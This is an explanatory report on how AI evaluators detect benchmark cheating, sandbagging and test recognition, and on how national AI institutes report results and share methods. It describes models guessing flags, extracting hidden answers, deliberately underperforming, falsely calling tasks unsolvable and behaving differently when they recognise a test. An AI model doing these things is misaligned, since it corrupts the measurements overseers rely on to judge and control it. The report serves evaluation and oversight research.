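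The percentages look small partly because they pool the runs of all models. All five cases of improper repair came from o4-mini, which attempted each of the 498 tasks once, so they raised its score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same three or so of the 15 tasks. A model that exploited three such loopholes on every attempt could gain 20 unearned percentage points. All the figures are lower bounds, because staff confirmed the successful cases by hand but may have missed others.

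Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model in the Cybench comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Some agents on CVE-Bench edited their local copy of the target's code to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the real target. How often cheating succeeds depends on the test as well as the model, and a benchmark that has been safe for years may become vulnerable when a more capable model is tested. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, both among the more capable models in the comparison, solved any task by searching the web.

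NIST describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic measured cheating by creating "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Because these tasks have no honest solution, the results probably overstate how often the same models cheat on ordinary tasks.

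CAISI now runs coding tests offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, while its cyber tests allow agents to install software and visit a short list of sites. CAISI also recommends hiding some of the scoring checks from agents, restoring any test files they may have altered, and deleting leftover files that contain the solution. The centre once left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open.

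The centre also rewrote its task rules. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden agents to look up further details of the vulnerability but had never told them to use it. The ban could have stopped a careful agent from downloading the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rules allow the download and count a crash by other means as a failure. Such rules make a comparison fair only if the evaluator enforces them, because otherwise models that ignore them score higher.

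### METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

When a model cheats often, its score can depend more on how the evaluator counts the cheating than on anything else in the test. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run in the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

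METR published three estimates of the model's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the suite's reliable range |

The same runs can produce very different results depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. For example, a model might attempt ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 per cent, and the horizon appears to be shorter than 16 hours. Counting it as success gives 80 per cent, and the horizon appears to be much longer. Discarding the five cheating runs gives 60 per cent, based on half as many runs.

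Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model would never have solved the task without the loophole, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that the tasks the model cheats on are much like those it solves or fails honestly, but it may cheat most on the tasks that are hardest to solve honestly. In METR's test, discarding them also removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

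The lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 may still be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, this estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That is reasonable, but it means the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR understood their review to cover only confidential material and did not change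 its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Rerunning the test with the loopholes closed would provide the missing evidence. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might also reduce cheating. The evaluator would then have to rerun older models too, as with any change to a test.

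### How transcript review finds these errors

A transcript often shows whether an agent found the answer or worked it out, which a pass mark alone does not. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give a procedure for reading transcripts at scale. The group includes staff from UK AISI, the US centre and METR. Evaluators choose a question, organise the transcripts in a database, explore some of them, and narrow the question to searchable signals. They then build a scanner (an automated search for those signals), check it against human judgement, and use the results.

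For the exploration, the paper recommends choosing transcripts that are likely to be informative. A success in suspiciously few steps may come from a shortcut, and a run that hit a limit may have had too tight a cap or a faulty tool. It also recommends looking at tasks where repeated attempts gave very different results, and at models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Staff can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some.

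In the paper's main example, a model scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, and researchers who read some of its failed runs saw it decline steps as too dangerous or stop halfway. They first searched the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many different ways for that to work. They then asked a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It had to read each transcript in full because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task.

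The scanner matched human labels on 99 per cent of 400 samples. On the simpler question of whether the model had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged refusals that are real with the share of real refusals that are flagged, and its maximum is 1. The review also showed that some models had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable, so the researchers added this to their definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner again.

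Those numbers are probably close to the best a scanner can do. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one of the researchers supplied the labels. Cheating is harder to recognise because it depends on what counts as a legitimate solution. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving the scanner each task's intended solution, the original score, and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Three language models reviewed each transcript and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the centre reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. Its reviewers wrongly flagged far fewer transcripts once they had the intended solution.

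Scanners also make mistakes. Dubois and colleagues warn that a scanner sometimes starts doing the task it is meant to grade, loses track of a long transcript, or reports something that is not in it. A person can check each claim quickly if the scanner has to cite the relevant message. Evaluators should validate the scanner again whenever they change the model behind it.

Evaluators also need to read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag. If it flags 20 of 1,000 transcripts and staff confirm all 20, they have learned nothing about the other 980. If they read 98 of those, chosen at random, and find one more case, the scanner has probably missed about ten in total, though an estimate based on one case is very uncertain.

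### Testing whether elicitation can recover a hidden ability

Sandbagging is the hardest of these errors to find, because the model itself produces the misleading evidence. Sometimes the model's written reasoning reveals it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. If a model deliberately answered wrongly without writing down its reasons, evaluators would see only wrong answers, which look the same as ignorance.

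Researchers can measure how well a technique exposes hidden ability only if they know how much ability there is to find, so they create models with a known hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the researchers then tried to reach that score without the password.

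Further training worked well on these models, most of which had about 7 billion parameters and were small even for 2024. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked abilities on other kinds, including abilities behind a different password.

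Training recovered less of the models' ability when the examples were poor. Models trained on a weaker model's answers did better than that weaker model but did not reach their own full ability, however many examples they saw. On a task that involved explaining faults in code, even models trained on good examples fell well short of their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their grades. This often recovered most of the ability if the initial training examples were good enough. Tests of abilities beyond those of human experts may therefore give scores that are too low, because nobody could write good examples for them.

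*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, used a stronger lock that also affects the model's internal representations. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered it on a coding task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both kinds of lock. It reports that supplying the opening words of the model's answer, which requires no training, only partly recovers the ability.

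In these experiments, the researchers knew that every model was hiding something. Evaluators normally don't know whether a model is hiding anything, and UK AISI tested that situation in an auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless a trigger was present. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had odd but harmless habits. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

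In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged all three honest models to be probable sandbaggers and recommended one of the two actual sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. Prompting misled the team because it raised some honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers', and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores. One of the honest models was a copy of the team's small trusted reference model, altered only to appear larger. The team expected higher scores from a model of its apparent size and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95 per cent.

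In the second phase, the blue team had 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test brought out one sandbagger's full performance, and the team then identified that model with confidence. The team ran out of time before trying this on the other sandbagger's security tasks, and it finished with two correct classifications out of five. Later analysis showed that the same training would have raised the other sandbagger's score by about 35 points, while the trigger raised it by only 13. The size of a jump after training is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

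Training failed in several other cases. Teaching the models not to refuse had no effect on the sandbaggers, since they were not refusing. Training on one test and measuring on another worked on the model that underperformed broadly but not on the one that underperformed selectively. A correct example sometimes helped honest models too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, which the blue team mistook for a sign of sandbagging.

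That last problem is more or less serious depending on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator looking for the upper bound of a model's ability can accept the higher score if it comes from tasks not used in the training, but accusing a model or its developer of hiding an ability requires much stronger evidence. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on examples of the test itself as the best short-term remedy, but evaluators with only AL1 access cannot use it because that level excludes fine-tuning.

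The result may also be too optimistic. Taylor and colleagues caution that artificially locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back for its own reasons, because such a model might resist the training. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. On the other hand, a model that has to reason about when to hold back may reveal this in its chain of thought, which these models did not.

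### When a model recognises the test

A model can adapt its behaviour to a test only if it can tell a test from real use, and current models often can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. It measured their accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best.

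This measurement also required elicitation, because questions that brought out one model's awareness worked poorly on another. Li and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model. A fixed set of questions would have understated awareness by up to 0.08. The models also responded to style, since all of them rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use.

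The scores show how well models recognise a test when someone asks them to. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, but that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Their transcripts of real use came from public sources and may differ from a developer's traffic. Counting how often models mention being tested without being asked gives a lower bound. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation.

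Evaluators use a model's behaviour in tests to infer how it will behave in use. If the model acts differently when it recognises a test, the result describes only its behaviour under observation. This particularly affects propensity evaluations, because a model may follow the rules only while it believes someone is watching. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

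Capability scores are more robust to a model knowing it is being tested, because a model that tries its hardest still shows what it can do. The score is wrong if the model uses that knowledge to hold back or cheat. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and then got around the test using the reasoning skill it was supposed to measure.

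The evidence is mixed on how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and work on open-weight reasoning models in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers. When a model recognises a test, evaluators therefore have reason to check the transcripts for signs that it acted on that recognition, but not to throw out the score on that basis alone.

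Evaluators can remove some of the clues that let a model recognise a test. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the agent a file path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers discovered this only later. Li and colleagues suggest publishing a test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

Even transcripts that show no cheating can be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because any more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up too. If a later model cheats less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell which from an ordinary pre-release test, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

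## Judging and reporting whether the effort was enough

Officials who act on a test usually see only the report, and the hardest finding to judge in it is that a model could not do something. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network built around operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI announcement quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

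The April finding was correct for the version AISI had tested, and AISI had qualified it carefully. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the runs showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI also expected scores on its simulated networks to keep rising beyond the limit of 100 million tokens. An official who remembered only "could not complete" would have missed both points. Both versions are called Mythos Preview, so the name alone doesn't identify which one the finding was about.

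### Why failures prove less than successes

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure proves only that one version of the model did not do it in one attempt with one setup. Saying that a model "cannot" do the task implies that it would also fail with every prompt, scaffold, token budget and round of training that a user might plausibly try. No evaluator can try them all, so the finding rests partly on a judgement about the evaluator's own elicitation, namely that the untried options would not have done much better.

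Chance also makes it harder to judge whether the effort was enough. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones, and it completed the attack once. If they had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of seeing no success.

They also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3's result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent on similar flaws. Solving (1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.07, the rate at which 41 failures in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading here because it gives zero when p is zero, as if the result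 were certain. More runs would lower the 7 per cent bound but never bring it to zero, and the bound applies only to the setup that the institutes used.

### When a capability curve levels off

The most direct evidence of sufficient effort is a capability curve that has stopped rising. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns, a timeout or poor handling of the context window can flatten a curve while the model could still do useful work. A plateau can also mean different things for different models. On The Last Ones, two models' curves levelled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newer Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

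A curve can be flat because the model has not yet had its first success. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a curve of completed attacks that ended at 20 million would stay at zero, while the number of steps completed could still be rising. Evaluators should therefore record partial progress wherever the task allows it.

With few runs, one or two successes can decide whether a curve counts as flat. AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs each, give 355 runs per model. One extra success during the last doubling of the token budget adds 0.28 percentage points, a slope of 0.94 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is just under the one-point threshold for a plateau. A second extra success raises the slope to 1.9 points, and the curve counts as still rising.

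By July 2026, AISI was trying to establish "minimum informative budgets", which are token budgets large enough that extra tokens no longer extend a model's reach, meaning the range of tasks it can do at all. Reach is a better basis than the average score for a finding that a model cannot do a task, because the average can keep rising as the model becomes more reliable at tasks it could already do. AISI also reports how reach and reliability change with the budget, so that readers can tell whether a model did poorly because it is weak or because the test gave it too few tokens.

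However, if reach requires two solutions in five runs, as in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, it leaves out rare successes. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt has only about an 8 per cent chance of meeting that standard, yet someone who made 50 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Evaluators therefore need to set a minimum number of attempts as well as a minimum budget, and they will have to check both again for each new generation of models.

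### Second teams and reference models

METR's 2024 guidelines suggest having another team try to improve the score. If the second team has enough time, skill and access but fails, that is good evidence that the original effort was enough. OpenAI in effect acted as the second team for ARC-AGI-3, where changing two settings nearly tripled its model's score, but it had a commercial reason to look for improvements. A developer has much less reason to look when a higher score would show that its model is dangerous.

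Two teams' methods can also share a flaw. McFadyen and colleagues used a ReAct-style scaffold, a simple loop of reasoning and action, in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. CAISI, as the US centre was then called, used Inspect's built-in ReAct agent to test the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. If such an agent handles some model badly, British and American scores may both be too low, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

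Agreement between evaluators is even weaker evidence when they used different tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, as the British and American institutes did. Irregular used its own tasks, so its result supports the ranking but doesn't show whether the institutes could have obtained higher scores on theirs.

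Running the elicitation procedure on a familiar reference model can also expose faults in the procedure. METR suggests using a password-locked model as a stricter check. If the procedure works, the model should score the same with or without the lock.

Such a check covers only the parts of the setup that it uses. The US centre hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. That makes damaged weights or badly formatted inputs unlikely. But those questions don't require the model to use a command line or recover from errors, so the check would not have caught a faulty agent. The centre acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the model does work as an agent, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budget. Checking the setup with an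 old reference model can also mislead, since that model may reach its known score within a budget that would stop a newer model before it finished.

### Reviewed failures, declarations and safety margins

METR wants evaluators to read every final run that fell short of the best possible score and record why, so that a third party can check the explanations. It also suggests looking at how success varies with difficulty. An agent should do well on easy tasks and gradually worse on harder ones. Many failures on easy tasks therefore suggest a fault in the elicitation.

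A transcript shows where a run stopped but may not show what would have helped the model get further. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the runs whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A better scaffold might help with the second problem, so the distinction matters to anyone who treats the result as the limit of the model's ability.

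At the end of a test, METR asks evaluators to make two declarations. The first is that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and do not expect another team to improve on it significantly. The second is that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. The evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably do so. Ideally, others would later check both declarations by trying to improve the score and comparing the projected abilities with what agents go on to do.

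A team that has tried very little can honestly sign the first declaration, because it knows of no easy improvement. The declaration is therefore worth little without a record of what the team tried, though it still helps by committing the team to a prediction that others can test.

A safety margin is the gap between the measured result at which a government acts and the level of ability that worries it. Suppose a ministry worries about models that can complete eight-hour cyber tasks, but its institute can use only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimated that time horizons were about six or seven times as long at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million. The ministry should therefore act when the measured horizon reaches about 70 minutes, roughly a seventh of eight hours.

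That margin allows only for a larger token budget. A better scaffold or further training could raise the horizon again. A margin based on last year's models may also be too small, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The ministry could choose a much wider margin, but it would then act against some models that pose no such danger.

### What a usable report contains

ISED, the federal ministry that leads the Canadian institute, published the institute's guidance on reporting, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, in July 2026. Under the guidance, evaluators should be as open as possible by default, except about details that would help attackers or spoil the test. At a minimum, they should state the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

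ISED is particularly thorough on scoring. If a language model graded the answers, the report should give that model's version and prompt, and explain how far people checked its grades. ISED also recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent interval from 74 to 89 per cent, so a score of 87 may not show that another model is better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends human baselines, which help readers judge whether a score of 10 per cent is strong or weak.

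ISED lists the model version, temperature and prompts as model settings, but not the scaffold, token budget, hosting provider or settings that evaluators tried and rejected, although these can determine whether an agent succeeds. AISI's study with Irregular asks evaluators to disclose token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the test stopped it early.

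The table below combines these requirements into a list of what another institute would need. It applies the list to two government evaluations that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro: AISI's comparison of open and closed models, and the US centre's May 2026 report.

| What the report should state | AISI | The US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Model names and release months | V4 Pro at maximum reasoning effort, with the developer's recommended settings |
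| Provider | Not the developers' own services; no provider named | Hosted by the centre on rented cloud chips |
| Safeguards | Open models rarely refused; a few repeat attempts got past V4 Pro's refusals | Not stated |
| Scaffold | Not named | Inspect's ReAct agent |
| Budget | 2.5 million tokens per narrow task; 100 million on The Last Ones | 1 million "weighted" tokens per cyber task |
| Attempts | Five per narrow task; ten on The Last Ones | Not stated |
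| Scoring | Average success rate; steps completed | Share of tasks solved; V4 Pro's cyber score estimated from a subset |
| Uncertainty | Spread between runs on The Last Ones; no interval for the lag in months | 95 per cent intervals for the combined ability score; none for the lag |
| Settings tried and discarded | None listed; AISI did no elicitation specific to these models | None listed |

### Reading the two results together

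The two governments appear to disagree about DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI found it comparable on narrow cyber tasks to a leading closed model released five months earlier, while the US centre put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about two months behind.

Most of the difference between the two governments' figures may come from what they measured. The centre's figure combines 16 benchmarks in five fields, and cyber skills count for only a fifth of it. On the one cyber benchmark in the centre's test of V4 Pro, the model's estimated score was 32 per cent, against 46 per cent for Opus 4.6. AISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, so the cyber results are compatible. The budgets are harder to compare because the centre counts weighted tokens and AISI counts total tokens.

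The centre combined the benchmarks using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should solve about 76 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance. The margin of error on each score is less than 30 points, but it covers only statistical error. If the ReAct agent suits V4 Pro badly, V4 Pro's score will be too low, and the margin will not widen to reflect this.

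Poor elicitation could explain some of the gap between the centre's result and DeepSeek's, but probably not all of it. V4 Pro also scored lower than Opus 4.6, at 46 per cent against 63 per cent, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles for which the centre lists no agent or token budget. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

AISI concludes that the leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. That range fits GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on The Last Ones. But it understates the gap for V4 Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, a model that came out seven months earlier and was already behind the best closed models of its time.

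The narrow tasks are firmer evidence. AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones, so the low token cap probably does not explain the lag. AISI also says that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty, but only eight of the 70 tasks in its main comparison are at expert level. Always solving or always failing one more of those eight would change the expert-level score by 12.5 points.

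AISI says its setup "likely slightly" underestimates what the open models can do. It cites no experiment for "slightly", and it did not try further training, which anyone can do with open weights. Better elicitation might therefore shorten the open models' lag behind the closed ones, although the closed models could also have scored higher with more effort.

The price of a run also matters. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI gave both models the same number of tokens, but a criminal group could make about 71 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Those extra runs could include a rare success that AISI's ten runs missed.

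## How national institutes exchange methods and access

The British and American institutes could each test DeepSeek V4 Pro without asking permission, because its weights are public. Checking another government's result on a closed model is harder. An institute needs the method and, ideally, the test items, the full results and access to the same model. Different rules govern how each of these is shared between governments, and in 2026 methods were shared far more freely than results or access.

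### What limits each kind of exchange

Methods are the easiest to share. An institute can usually publish its own scaffold or procedure for sorting failures without anyone else's consent, and any government can then use it, even without signing an agreement. NIST's draft guidance and AISI's elicitation checklist both reached other institutes this way.

Test items lose value when they circulate, because they may end up in the training data of later models. An institute can avoid that risk by describing how it builds and grades its tasks while keeping the tasks to itself, but then its partner can't repeat the test exactly.

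Sharing results often involves a company as well as two governments. Suppose AISI finds a way around an unreleased model's safeguards. The Canadian institute would want to know, but AISI's agreement with the developer may require it to keep the finding confidential until the developer fixes the problem.

An institute usually cannot give another institute access to a closed model, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer decides who can use it. The developer's government may also intervene.

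### Open software and joint papers

Software conveys a method more completely than a written description, because another institute can run it. AISI released its testing toolkit, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. Researchers use it to set up multi-step tests, score them, compare models and keep detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests, many of them public benchmarks. AISI reports in its announcement of a later release that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its cloud testing platform on Inspect.

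Less is public about which governments use Inspect. AISI writes that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and related sandboxing tools, but it doesn't name them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion article by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), also refers to several national institutes without listing them. The US centre is a confirmed user, since it named Inspect's agent in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

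Common software such as Inspect lets an institute send a partner its setup as code and keep its tasks on its own machines. The two institutes first have to agree on the version and settings, because two teams can both use Inspect and still give a model very different tools. If the same model, with the same setup and token budget, then solves 40 per cent of British tasks and 55 per cent of Canadian ones, the institutes can largely rule out the scaffold as the reason, though they would still have to consider chance and the difficulty of the tasks.

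Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar toolkit called Moonshot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions both Inspect and Moonshot in its best-practice document. Both come with many public benchmarks installed. The Network recommends established frameworks like these because evaluators make fewer mistakes than when they write everything themselves, and because other people can repeat the test more easily. It does not favour either toolkit or list the members that use Moonshot.

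An institute also needs somewhere to run all this. In June 2026, AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which describes the infrastructure around its tests in five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | The framework for writing and scoring tests |
| Isolate | Containment for untrusted code, matched to the risk of the work |
| Connect | A controlled link to developers' models, with records of use and limits on cost |
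| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power |
| Scale | Supercomputing for the largest open-weight models |

AISI links to the code for each layer where it is open. A researcher can take one component, and a government can use the whole design as a model for its own platform. AISI calls the Playbook a snapshot and plans to keep updating it. Less than six weeks after releasing it, AISI discovered the July incident in its cyber tests, which led it to tighten internet access and monitoring. A government that built its platform from the June version should check whether it needs those changes too.

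Institutes also exchange methods through joint papers, and the practice of searching transcripts for cheating shows how quickly a method can spread. The US centre published its own search in November 2025. Staff from AISI, the US centre and METR then helped write the seven-step guide to reading transcripts at scale. By July 2026, about eight months after the US centre's publication, the ten-member Network was citing both works and recommending automated scanners to evaluators. Nobody had to share a private task or a closed model for the method to spread.

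### Agreements between two governments

The UK and the US agreed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes intended to develop a shared approach to model evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. They also planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, joint research and possible staff exchanges. They would share information across all their activities, subject to national law and contracts.

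The reference to contracts could cover the institutes' agreements with developers. If so, a company can keep a finding from the other government by making it confidential. The summary also describes every item as something the institutes "intend" to do, which suggests that neither side gained an enforceable right.

The official accounts differ on whether the agreement covers model access. AISI's announcement lists sharing access among the agreement's purposes. The government's summary does not mention it, and the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* introduces the agreement as one about information, close cooperation and exchanges of experts. The full memorandum may say more than the summary. But even an explicit promise could cover only access that the institutes were free to share. For example, they needed the companies' cooperation when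 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024.

The UK has also made similar arrangements with several other countries. AISI lists most of them among its announcements:

| Partner | Date | What the public statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| France (the research institute Inria) | February 2024 | Joint work on AI safety research |
| Canada | May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods |
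| Australia | May 2026 | Best practice in evaluation; research findings |
| Germany | June 2026 | Safe development of advanced AI and rigorous study of its risks |
| Norway | November 2026 | Possible exchanges on security, testing and evaluation practice, and on capabilities and risks |

These agreements include Norway, which is not a member of the Network, and Germany, which is represented there only through the European Union. Their terms are mostly loose. For example, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries to regular exchanges on methods, but only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

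Under the Canadian agreement, the two governments will also send sensitive reports through the channels of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* names both countries' national cybersecurity agencies as possible channels for the cybersecurity part of the work. Governments already trust these channels with secrets, so they don't have to build a new system for AI reports.

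The Network's members are therefore unlikely to receive the same information. Only four of the ten, Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, belong to Five Eyes. France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the EU would need another arrangement to receive the same reports.

Neither statement specifies whether the governments will exchange private test items, unreleased scores or only written warnings. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether one institute has checked another's work or just accepted its conclusion.

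### From safety institutes to a network for measurement

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* described the meeting in February 2026. By then the Network had its present name, which omits "safety", and the UK was its coordinator for 2026. The British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

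The members reported agreeing on several general principles. Evaluators should state their objectives before they start. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation used, in enough detail for others to repeat it. Evaluators should also test models in different languages and cultural settings, because safeguards that work in one language may fail in another.

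These principles allow many different practices, and the members left five harder questions open: whether an evaluation needs a risk model (a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm), what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible a reporting template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another machine-learning conference, ICML. By then, individual members had written papers on three of these questions: the French institute on limited resources, the Canadian institute on what to share, and Singapore's institute on testing whole systems. According to UK AISI, Singapore's paper recommended using realistic test environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result. Each paper is the work of one institute, so it doesn't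 commit the other members. UK AISI's account of the meeting mentions no similar paper on risk models or reporting templates.

The Network completed its first best-practice document at the time of the Seoul meeting. It covers automated evaluations, in which a program or a language model grades the answers, and assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests. It explains how to choose a purpose and a benchmark, run the test, and find faults.

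The Network bases much of its guidance on NIST's AI 800-2, including three principles of test design: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. It also refers readers to NIST for details on choosing benchmarks, adjusting a model's settings and writing the code. The Network mainly adds advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation, where it draws on AISI's protocol.

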